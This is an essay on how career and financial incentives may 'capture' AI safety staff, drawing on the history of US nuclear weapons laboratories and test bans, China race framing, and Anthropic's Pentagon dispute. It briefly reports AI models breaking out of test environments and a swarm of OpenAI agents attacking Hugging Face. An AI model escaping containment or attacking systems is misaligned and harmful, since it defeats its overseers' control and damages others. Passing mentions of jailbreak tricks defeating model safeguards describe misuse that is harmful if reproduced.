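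Leaving government can bring a large rise in pay, in AI as in the professions researchers have studied. Tabakovic and Wollmann estimate that a patent examiner earning about $104,000 could start at up to $160,000 as a patent attorney, a rise of about 54 per cent. Miller and Curry put the top salary for a federal prosecutor with ten years' experience at about $190,000, while partners in top law firms earn roughly $550,000 if they don't own a share of the firm and about $1.9 million if they do. An AI specialist earning $190,000 in government could more than double her salary by taking one of the $405,000 engineering jobs that Anthropic advertised in 2026. That is a smaller rise than a prosecutor gets by becoming a partner, though shares in the company could make it much larger.

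General conflict-of-interest rules for public servants offer some protection. US criminal law bars a federal official from working on a matter that affects a company's finances while she is negotiating a job there. British civil servants may need permission to join a company they have dealt with, and EU staff must notify their institution of any new job they take within two years of leaving. If Nadia worked for the US government, she would have to stop testing a company's models once job talks began. But the patent examiners also favoured nearby firms that never hired them, and a rule about negotiations would not cover that.

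In some ways Nadia's position resembles a patent examiner's. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so she can guess years in advance who might hire her. Those companies see her work closely, but little of it is public. The British and American institutes also rely on companies for voluntary access, which gives their staff another reason to avoid offending them. The EU AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand information and impose fines. Its staff therefore have less reason to worry about access, though they could still hope for a job at one of the companies.

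Nadia can also impress a company by finding flaws in its models. If she gets around its safeguards, its engineers learn that she is good at her job, and the company can fix the problem before someone exploits it. She would be less welcome if she recommended a three-month delay. An ambitious tester will therefore probably search hard for technical flaws but recommend only mild responses to them. The US institute's report that publicly known tricks got around the protections on a Claude model fits this pattern, but a tester with no career plans could have reported the same thing.

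There is less reason to expect institute staff who came from companies to favour the industry. The studies of earlier careers mostly found no effect, and some people leave AI companies because what they saw there alarmed them. A safety insider may also want to join a company to make it safer, and might be willing to join only one she already trusted. Her favourable reports on it would then reflect an opinion she held before she thought of working there.

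Testers' private estimates, collected before a company saw their reports, could also help test these predictions. Years later, researchers could compare how a tester judged the company that later hired her with how she judged other companies, and with how her colleagues judged the same models.

The small number of staff would make such a study difficult. Suppose testers normally approve 60 per cent of models, but favour future employers about as much as patent examiners do, by approving 15 per cent more of their models. They would then approve 69 per cent of those models, and their objections would fall by almost a quarter, from 40 to 31 in every 100. If 20 testers left for companies after each judging five of their future employer's models, researchers would have 100 judgements to study. Even if those judgements were independent, the researchers would have little better than an even chance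 of detecting the bias.

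## Nuclear weapons laboratories and the test bans

Government AI institutes are too young for anyone to compare their staff's judgements with what happened decades later, but the American nuclear weapons laboratories have a longer record. Two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, designed every American nuclear weapon. From the 1950s onwards, presidents who considered banning nuclear tests asked these laboratories whether the country could manage without testing. The laboratories knew more about the weapons than anyone else, but much of their work depended on the tests that a ban would have ended.

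### Clean bombs and hidden tests

On 24 June 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, who had founded Livermore five years earlier, visited President Eisenhower. They told him that further tests would let them develop "clean" hydrogen bombs, which would produce very little radioactive fallout. Fear of fallout was the public's main objection to testing, and Teller and Lawrence used it to argue for more tests.

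Two days later Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, according to the *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of the history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. But his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, urged him not to change his policy on a test ban. In August, Eisenhower offered to suspend tests for up to two years under certain conditions (*Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension Among Disarmament Proposals*, 1957). The visit seems to have affected his statements about bombs more than his policy on testing.

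Designers could make bombs much cleaner, and Teller and Lawrence told reporters that some weapons were already 96 per cent "pure". But even a bomb with no fallout of its own would release neutrons that make the ground radioactive. In *Memorandum From Bethe to Killian*, Bethe told Eisenhower's science adviser that these neutrons would create at least about 1 per cent as much radioactivity as an ordinary fission bomb, so there was little point in making bombs any cleaner than that.

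Another physicist, Isidor Rabi, told Eisenhower in October 1957 that accepting Teller and Lawrence's views had been a great mistake (Goodpaster, 1957, *Memorandum of a Conference With the President*). Supporters of testing pointed out that Rabi and Bethe had also opposed building the hydrogen bomb, so each side could accuse the other of reaching its conclusion before looking at the evidence.

The argument then moved to whether the Soviet Union could test in secret. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to study ways of detecting explosions, including sampling air and recording seismic waves, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. They concluded that about 180 monitoring posts could identify most explosions down to 5 kilotons, about a third the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American underground tests that autumn suggested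 the posts might miss explosions of up to 20 kilotons.

Teller and others looked for further ways to cheat on a test ban. *Note From Gray to Goodpaster* mentions testing behind the moon, or a third of the way to the sun. Albert Latter of RAND had a more practical idea. He calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity would produce seismic waves about 300 times weaker than usual. Bethe, who favoured a ban, checked the theory and accepted it. In an American test in a salt cavern in 1966, the waves were about 70 times weaker.

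Opponents of a ban had therefore found a real loophole. They may have searched harder because they wanted to find one, but that doesn't make the physics wrong. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* shows that in 1960 American officials also wanted more research, under the name Project Vela, into detecting underground tests. Better detection would not have persuaded Teller, though. Gray noted that Teller thought a halt to testing would not be to America's advantage "in any case".

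### The 1963 treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests everywhere except underground. Goodby, a former American arms negotiator, explains that both sides had wanted a complete ban, partly because other countries could acquire nuclear weapons by testing underground.

The laboratories' leaders disagreed about the treaty in front of the Senate. Teller opposed it, and Livermore's director, John Foster, warned of its military disadvantages. Norris Bradbury, who directed Los Alamos, supported it. So did Herbert York and Harold Brown, who had both run Livermore before moving to jobs elsewhere. Bradbury's support is evidence that people did not have to leave a laboratory before they could favour a ban, because he was still in charge of Los Alamos, which had as much to lose as Livermore.

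The treaty did little harm to the laboratories. To win over the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Kennedy administration promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and continued support for the laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, and the United States carried out roughly 700 more tests before it stopped testing in 1992.

### The meeting with Carter

In May 1978 President Carter decided to seek a five-year ban on all nuclear tests. At a meeting on 12 June, his energy secretary, James Schlesinger, argued that if the ban ruled out even kiloton-sized tests, the country's ability to keep its weapons capabilities would depend mainly on whether the ban lasted three years or five, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. Three days later Schlesinger, whose department oversaw the weapons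 laboratories, arranged for their directors, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, to see Carter. They spent almost two hours arguing against the ban.

Agnew later told Mulkin, for *The View from San Diego*, that "Roger and I turned Carter around", citing as evidence how many enemies the meeting had made them. The directors probably strengthened the opposition, but Agnew's account gives them too much credit. The Joint Chiefs had opposed a complete ban since March 1977, according to Leonard (2017), who used Carter's archives. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, also blamed doubts about whether the Senate would approve a treaty. The National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge* shows that in July the secretary of state and the head of the arms control agency were still urging Carter to pursue the ban.

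Their main public argument was that without tests nobody could be sure old weapons still worked. Agnew had given a different reason in an April 1977 letter to a congressman, which FAS Public Interest Report (1978) quotes. He wrote that "the most significant aspect" of testing was that it preserved the ability to design and develop weapons. He expected that the existing stockpile could last at least ten years, twice as long as Carter's proposed ban, given enough money and materials and adequate non-nuclear tests.

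The Federation of American Scientists, which published the *FAS Public Interest Report*, campaigned for a ban, so the report's descriptions of opponents need some caution. The federation's director had visited both laboratories and asked staff whether there was any benefit in a treaty that would also stop Soviet weapons designers from testing. Agnew said "not much", and the head of his weapons programme said no. These answers are suspicious coming from people who feared Soviet weapons, because a ban would have slowed the development of those weapons too. However, some opponents thought the Soviet Union could force its scientists to stay at their laboratories while American scientists gradually left theirs.

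Donald Kerr, Schlesinger's official in charge of weapons, testified against a complete test ban while Carter was negotiating one. Leonard attributes this to the department's interest in continued testing. Kerr later became director of Los Alamos. His career prospects may have influenced his testimony, but he may equally have already held the views the laboratory wanted in a director.

### Could old weapons last without tests?

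Two months after the meeting, Bradbury, Carson Mark and Richard Garwin wrote to Carter to contradict the directors. Bradbury had run Los Alamos for 25 years, Mark had led its theoretical division for 26, and Garwin had been advising the laboratory since 1950. Their letter, printed in the FAS Public Interest Report's *Sunset Law on Federal Employees* issue, addressed only whether inspection and repair could keep the weapons working if nobody tried to improve them.

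They answered yes. Technicians already checked weapons by taking some apart and by firing others with harmless material in place of the nuclear fuel. They could replace a faulty part with one made to the original specifications or one with a small, carefully reviewed change, or they could replace the whole nuclear explosive with a design that had passed a test. The scientists wrote that fixing faults had almost never required a nuclear test. They had enjoyed working on improvements, such as safer explosives, but thought the country should give up untested improvements under a ban.

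Kerr replied that, given "real life pressures and fallible human nature", he feared laboratories would make poorly reasoned changes to weapons that would cause serious faults. He conceded that no weapon in the stockpile had decayed so far that it failed to work. The two sides therefore agreed about much of the evidence but disagreed about whether designers would refrain from changing their weapons.

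The three scientists' careers don't fit a simple theory of capture well. Bradbury and Mark had retired, so they no longer had to defend the laboratory's budget. But Bradbury had already supported the 1963 treaty while he was director, so retirement can't explain why he was open to a ban.

*A Low-Threshold Test Ban Is Feasible* (Feiveson, Paine and von Hippel, 1987) proposed a strict limit on the size of tests but would still have allowed an average of one larger test a year to check reliability. Six members of Congress then asked Livermore to let one of its physicists, Ray Kidder, study whether the stockpile needed testing. They chose someone who had already questioned the laboratory's position, so his report was not a random sample of opinion at Livermore, and neither was the directors' testimony.

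Kidder's (1987) *Maintaining the US Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons During a Low-Threshold or Comprehensive Test Ban* concluded that existing weapons were reliable and that the United States could remake them without explosive tests. In the same month, Miller, Brown and Alonso's (1987) *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* gave Livermore's official answer. It reported that, after entering the stockpile, about a third of the designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems.

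Kidder thought that most of those designs had caused trouble because nobody had tested them properly. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* argued that the laboratories should identify and correct any such weapons still in the stockpile. That would have justified testing a few weapons before a ban, but not testing indefinitely. Kidder also took safety seriously, and in 1991 he estimated how many tests certain safety improvements would need.

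Even a proven loss of reliability would not have settled whether to ban tests. The laboratories' knowledge of warheads gave them no special authority on whether such a loss would be dangerous. If both sides' weapons were less reliable, a surprise attack would be more dangerous for the attacker. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 missile silos, and every warhead that works destroys its target. If 90 per cent of each side's warheads work, both will fail at 1 per cent of the silos, so ten missiles survive and about nine of them work. If only 70 per cent work, 90 missiles survive and 63 of them work. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told the Senate in 1977 that some loss of confidence would therefore be a benefit on balance. Michael May, a former Livermore director, thought instead that it was dangerous to have doubts about weapons neither side could give up.

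### The stewardship bargain

In 1992 Congress made it official policy to have a complete ban on nuclear testing by 1996, but allowed up to 15 tests for safety and reliability first. Early the next year, President Clinton's national security staff, working mostly with the laboratories and the Pentagon, prepared a plan to carry out all 15. Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, paused the decision so that she could hear the other side.

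The case against testing reached O'Leary almost by accident. In *Working in the White House On Nuclear Nonproliferation and Arms Control*, von Hippel (1995) recalls that the activist Daniel Ellsberg passed his paper against the tests to senior officials. It was the first such argument to reach them. O'Leary's staff gave von Hippel a temporary security clearance and let him debate the laboratories' case. He found no faults in the weapons that needed fixing. One argument for testing was that senators might reject a ban unless the laboratories did some safety tests, because they had heard for so long that such tests were necessary.

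O'Leary decided against the tests. In return, the laboratories got the stockpile stewardship programme, which uses experiments, inspections and powerful computers to check weapons without exploding them. Von Hippel, who is not a neutral source, wrote that the programme was meant to preserve the laboratories' funding as well as their competence. The Los Alamos Study Group, which opposes the laboratories' weapons work, put the programme's cost at $4.5 billion a year in 1997, or $6 billion with waste management. By its figures, the comparable Cold War average was $3.7 billion a year, adjusted for inflation.

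This bargain fits the capture theory, since the laboratories accepted a ban once it no longer threatened their budgets. It also fits the expertise theory, because people who thought tests provided vital information would ask for another way to get it. The Joint Chiefs had argued in July 1977 that the laboratories would become critically important if testing stopped, according to Department of Defense records. Kidder also recommended setting aside money to maintain weapons without tests, in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons during a test ban*. Both sides wanted to pay for maintenance, though critics thought the programme was far larger than necessary.

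Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Days before the Senate voted on it in 1999, the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories testified that the stockpile stewardship programme was promising but that they could not guarantee its success. Opponents used this testimony against the treaty. On 13 October it received 48 votes in favour and 51 against, short of the 67 it needed to pass. Senators also disagreed about whether foreign tests could be detected, and many Republicans distrusted Clinton. The directors' caution is weak evidence of capture, because no honest scientist could have guaranteed the success of a programme that would take decades.

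### Ethics at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson spent two and a half years among Livermore's scientists for his book *Nuclear Rites*. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), he had been an anti-nuclear activist and became curious about the scientists after he debated one and liked him.

Gusterson met an unexpected number of liberals at the laboratory who had opposed the Vietnam War and Ronald Reagan's policies, which suggests that it had not simply hired people with hawkish politics. MIT News reports that three-quarters of the weapons scientists were active Christians, and some suffered when local churches campaigned against the laboratory. Many believed deeply that their work was moral. They reasoned that nuclear weapons prevent war by making it too terrible to start, so designing reliable weapons helps ensure that nobody uses them.

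Many recruits seem to have come for other reasons. In a passage reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, Gusterson quotes a former administrator who thought that most staff had needed work and accepted a well-paid job without thinking much about its morality. So they may have learned the ethical argument after they arrived. But the administrator had quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement, so he may have underestimated how much his colleagues had thought about the morality of the work.

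Gusterson interpreted nuclear tests as rites of passage. A young designer spent years preparing a device and then found out whether it worked as predicted. A success gave her status among her colleagues and confidence in her judgement. This could explain why designers found it hard to trust an untested weapon, even if nobody was thinking about budgets. The tests also gave designers real feedback, which made them better at their jobs.

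The fieldwork can't show how much the laboratory changed people. Those who thought the work immoral could choose not to apply, and those who came to think so could leave. The liberals who joined may have been the ones who already accepted nuclear deterrence. Only a study of recruits before and after they joined could have distinguished change from selection. Gusterson's own sympathy for the scientists is also hard to interpret, since he both learned a great deal about them and came to like them.

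### What the later assessments found

Since the mid-1990s, the laboratories' directors have had to report each year on whether the weapons are safe and reliable and whether the country needs a nuclear test. According to public summaries of their assessments up to the mid-2020s, they have found no such need. In October 2025 President Trump called for a return to testing, citing other countries' programmes rather than a fault in American weapons. His energy secretary said days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

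These assessments are strong evidence against Kerr's prediction that, without tests, the country would have to give up entire weapons systems. The directors went more than 30 years without asking for a test, while Carter's ban would have lasted five. The assessors had an interest in declaring their expensive programme a success, but independent scientists reached similar conclusions. In 2009 JASON, a group that advises the government, found that the laboratories could extend the lives of existing warheads for decades with no expected loss of confidence in them.

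Some of the laboratories' warnings were right, though. In 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported that an accidental nuclear explosion was more likely with some warheads than experts had believed. New computer calculations had helped to reveal the danger. Remaking parts to the original specifications also proved harder than Bradbury and his colleagues had suggested. In the 2000s the government found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material in a submarine warhead. Its first attempts failed partly because the original process had relied on an impurity that nobody had known was important. Scientists solved the problem without a nuclear test, but only after it had delayed work on the warhead by about a year.

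The laboratories were often right that weapons would be difficult to maintain, and wrong that only explosive tests could solve the problems. The directors of 1978 could not have known how powerful computers would become or how much Congress would spend on stewardship. But even Agnew's ten-year estimate, which assumed ample money, was long enough to cover the ban he opposed.

Over four decades, the main argument for testing changed from the need to develop clean bombs to the risk of Soviet cheating, and then to the reliability and safety of the weapons. Most laboratory leaders recommended testing throughout, which suggests that they favored it first and found reasons afterward. But the arguments may also have changed innocently, as scientists solved some problems and discovered others. Directors also had a reason for caution unrelated to money or friendship, since people would blame them for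 a weapon that failed but not for an arms race.

### How AI companies differ

Laboratory staff owned no shares that would lose value if testing stopped. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore for the government, which paid for everything. Agnew told Mulkin that people trusted him as a laboratory director because "you have nothing personal to gain", and that they became more suspicious after he left to run a nuclear power company. But he did have something to lose at Los Alamos, because about 6,000 of the town's 20,000 residents worked at the laboratory and his neighbours would have lost their jobs if it made cuts. Anthropic's staff can have similar loyalties as well as shares worth millions of dollars.

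The law also made the laboratories' secrets harder to share. Outside critics usually had to argue without seeing the designs, and an insider who disclosed them could go to prison. AI companies mostly protect their secrets through contracts, so they can choose to show an unreleased model to an outside critic. But the government controlled the clearances at the laboratories, so O'Leary could let von Hippel check their claims. An official who wanted a critic to check an AI company's claims might have to ask the company's permission.

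The laboratories also had a single customer, the government, which owned the weapons and could order the laboratories to stop testing, then pay them to do other work. An AI company with millions of customers can lose any one of them and keep operating, and nobody has offered to replace the revenue it would lose by not building its next model.

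## Race framing among safety-minded people

Race framing is the claim that one's own side must build advanced AI quickly because a rival would otherwise build it first. Many people who work on AI now fear that China will pull ahead, much as opponents of a nuclear test ban feared that the Soviet Union would cheat and do so. A safety insider who accepts the claim can support faster development and still think AI is just as dangerous. Marta might be as worried about her team's unfinished check as she was in her third month, yet support the release because she expects a delay to help a more reckless developer.

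The full argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will give a decisive advantage to whoever builds it first.
2. A hostile rival is close behind.
3. One's own side would use the technology more safely.
4. Slowing down would hand the lead to the rival.
5. The two sides cannot make an agreement that anyone could enforce.

Someone who thinks each of the five premises is 80 per cent likely, independently of the others, should put the chance that all of them are true at about 33 per cent. A 33 per cent chance could still justify hurrying if a rival's victory would be terrible enough, but people who fear extinction can use the same reasoning to justify slowing down.

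### Would a lead be decisive?

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a lead in AI could be decisive. He argued that AI would soon take over AI research, so a lead of months could become an overwhelming military advantage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives the more concrete example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

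This example supports a temporary advantage in hacking rather than lasting dominance. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that AI-driven drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained military units, and that a country with the best model can lag in all of these. An article in Lawfare adds that companies quickly copy each other's advances. Anthropic itself says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

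Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Dario Amodei's essays. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes it will obey the government that has it. If nobody can control the technology, winning the race may be worth very little.

### How close is China?

China's best models trail America's by several months or more, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cites an estimate that Anthropic's top model leads its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7 per cent. Both could be right, because a small difference in test scores may take months to close.

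The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in the policies these figures support, but the research group Epoch AI also found a large gap. Its *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest.

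Anthropic says Chinese companies keep up by exploiting loopholes in American chip export controls and by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. It therefore wants tighter controls. Another article in Lawfare reaches the opposite conclusion, because the gap between the two countries' models narrowed during three years of increasingly strict controls.

It is also unclear whether China's government is trying to win the same race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the country's main AI plan aims to spread AI through the economy and never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The government also has not gathered the country's chips into one large project. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want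 to build AGI, and the government could change its priorities if it thought America was about to succeed.

### Whose AI would be safer?

Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's AI institute found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Chinese companies often release models that anyone can download and strip of their protections.

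These differences are real, but they mostly concern misuse. They are less relevant to whether either country could control a superintelligence, and American models had broken out of test environments by the summer of 2026. Racing may also erode the safety advantage that is supposed to justify it. Suppose an American superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a Chinese one 30 per cent. If the race made American companies cut their testing short and raised their figure to 30 per cent, an American win would be no safer than a Chinese one. Anthropic agrees that a close race would discourage caution, but it proposes to address this by widening the American lead.

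### What would a slowdown cost?

Bauschard explains that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed. The gap shrinks by half a month every month, so it closes after 16 months. In that time the Americans make eight months' worth of progress, which gives them eight extra months for safety work. They would gain the same eight months by stopping completely.

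This calculation assumes that Chinese companies would maintain their speed without American progress to copy. If half their speed came from copying, halving the American speed would reduce theirs by a quarter. The gap would take 32 months to close, and the Americans would gain 16 months instead of eight. Anthropic's own claims about distillation therefore suggest that slowing down would gain more time than its chief executive's rule implies.

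In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) objects to any slowdown. Judging by Lifland's estimate of the effect of Anthropic's training delay, the benefit to China has so far been small.

### Could anyone enforce an agreement?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with limits on AI training. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model, and require approval for runs above 10²².

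Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which nobody could keep more than about $500,000 worth of specialised chips outside a monitored building. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, which governments could find through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Better algorithms could let people do more with fewer chips, so the agreement would also restrict some research, which is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would work if governments adopted it now, but they concede that governments don't yet have the political will.

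The two governments have begun to talk, though. They discussed AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026), and in September they agreed to a regular dialogue and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. China's account included the principle that AI should always remain under human control (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

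The talks undermine the claim that China will not discuss the dangers of AI. But they don't show that an agreement is enforceable, because neither country has accepted a limit on what it builds or let the other inspect its data centres.

Bessent said Beijing was interested in guardrails because America was ahead, and Anthropic also expects a large lead to help negotiations. But a large lead could frighten China. Bauschard cites a warning that Beijing might attack Taiwan or sabotage American projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Race rhetoric can also weaken the position of people in China who want restraint. Transformer describes a Chinese participant at a Shanghai conference who complained that America's AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety there.

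### Who adopted the argument, and when

Some researchers warned against race framing before it became common among people worried about AI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) argued that both race rhetoric and an actual race could encourage companies to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the national-security think tank CNAS, also argued that the idea of an AI arms race created new risks. Ó hÉigeartaigh still holds his view, and now calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

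OpenAI's Sam Altman was already making the race argument in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had started a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep pace. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Safety-minded people in government took up the argument later. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a general concern about the misuse of AI narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. Transformer names Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, among the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022. Another was Tarun Chhabra, who later joined Anthropic and defended the controls before the Senate (Chhabra (2025)). He worked on them before Anthropic employed him, so it looks as though the company hired someone who already held this view, rather than changing his mind.

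Aschenbrenner's concern also predates his financial interest. By his own account, he warned OpenAI's board in 2023 that foreign spies could steal the company's secrets, and received a reprimand for it. He published *Situational Awareness* after leaving OpenAI, then started an investment fund that holds shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies. The fund can't explain why he first believed the argument, though it does give him a reason to keep believing it.

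At a conference in 2017, while he worked at OpenAI, Amodei warned that technological races between countries could lead to safety disasters. In July 2023, he told the Senate that the United States should secure its chip supply to keep its lead. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly, keep key chips from their rivals, and offer those rivals a share of the benefits if they cooperated. The physicist Max Tegmark replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that this strategy would harm America's security.

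In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips and that America should not help it catch up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements. Amodei didn't oppose competition in his 2017 warning either, so his views on China seem to have changed mainly in emphasis.

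The clearer change came in September, when Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about later dangers. He said he changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders can assess both reasons, and his view moved away from speed, the opposite of what one would expect from capture. But he still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

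Governments adopted the language of national security too. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. In June the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it new duties, including assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition. Ministers and political appointees made these changes, so the new names are poor evidence of what the staff believed. Both institutes continued to test models for dangerous abilities.

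### Sound, convenient or merely persuasive?

Safety-minded people might accept race framing because it is sound or because their employer benefits from speed. They might also use it because officials won't listen to anything else.

Many people who have nothing to gain from speed accept the premise that if one country slows down alone, others will catch up. Scher and colleagues want to stop superintelligence altogether, yet estimate that an American pause would buy only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, also wants to help supporters of a slowdown but starts by explaining why one country can't achieve it alone. These writers differ from Amodei mainly over whether an agreement could work. If capture has distorted the race argument inside AI companies, it has more likely distorted views on that question than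 estimates of who would catch up. These writers could also be too optimistic about enforcing a halt because they are committed to one.

Financial interest seems to influence what people conclude from the argument that America must beat China in AI. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, wants to keep chips from them. OpenAI has cited China in asking for looser copyright rules, and a Meta-funded group has cited it in opposing state regulation. These policies can't all be the best way to beat China, but each suits the business of the company behind it.

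Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is similarly suspicious of Amodei, who called for a slowdown when his company was ahead and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead might want the whole race to slow down. But if self-interest can explain both Anthropic's support for racing and its support for slowing, an observer can't infer much from either position about whether self-interest caused it.

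Officials respond to talk of China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done if they "attach the word China" to it. At a 2025 conference, government and business leaders agreed that America must win the race with China but disagreed about regulation and chip sales, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Safety advocates in Washington therefore have good reason to use the same language. Beall (2025), for instance, told Congress that superintelligence could be an existential crisis if anyone built it, "particularly a hostile nation", and his first recommendation was to protect American technology from China's military.

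Insiders would have little reason to use race framing among themselves if it were only a tactic. Jacob Coxon sometimes sensed paranoia about China at Anthropic, which suggests that at least some of its staff believe the argument. Someone who began by using it as a tactic may also have come to believe it. Moore and colleagues thought this could happen to people who argue for a client.

In a post quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), Coxon himself accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Many of the employees who signed the Pacing the Frontier statement in July presumably own shares, which gives them the same interest in speed as their employers, but this has not convinced them that international coordination is hopeless. They could still think that slowing down unilaterally would fail.

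### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence that the company did not use race framing only to please the government. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restrictions, but the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any limits, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

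In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a similar designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

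Anthropic's refusal matched what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he urged great caution about autonomous weapons and surveillance even in democracies, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In June, he warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse. He also called for a ban on the domestic use of autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

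The dispute is good evidence that accepting the race argument doesn't make a company accept every demand that officials justify on national security grounds. It is weaker evidence about whether the company is captured by its own interests. The $200 million order that Anthropic reportedly gave up was small for a company of its size, and giving it up may have pleased employees and customers. The company also objected to how the military would use its models, not to how fast anyone was building them. Bessent could therefore still praise Mythos in April as a breakthrough that would keep America ahead of China, as the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* reports.

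The dispute also weakens the premise that one's own side would use AI more safely. Anthropic's case for an American lead depends on democratic governments being more trustworthy with powerful AI than China's. In this dispute, the US government refused to rule out the uses Anthropic feared most and penalised the company for asking. An American insider can still reasonably prefer a government that courts and voters can restrain. But if she has never asked what her own government would do with the lead, her belief that it would use AI more safely probably comes from the people around her.

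## Safeguards against capture

A safeguard that blocks one cause of capture may do nothing about another. If an AI company employee sold her shares, she would still work with the same colleagues. A law against firing her for speaking up would not help her notice a danger she had stopped seeing. Researchers have tested some safeguards in banks, government agencies and laboratories, but hardly any in AI companies.

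### Cash, divestment, pledges and recusal

If AI companies paid safety staff in cash instead of shares, the staff's savings would no longer rise and fall with the company's value. Staff would lose little if the cash was worth as much as the shares. But if a company withheld the shares without replacing their value, researchers who care about both safety and money would have a reason to work on making models more powerful instead. The benefit of paying cash is also uncertain, because advisers on a flat fee in experiments by Moore and colleagues still favoured their client's side, although the sums were only a few dollars.

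An employee who already has shares can sell them, but only as fast as the company's restrictions allow. A binding pledge to charity would remove more of the conflict if the charity received the shares early and sold them at once, because the gift's value would then no longer depend on the share price.

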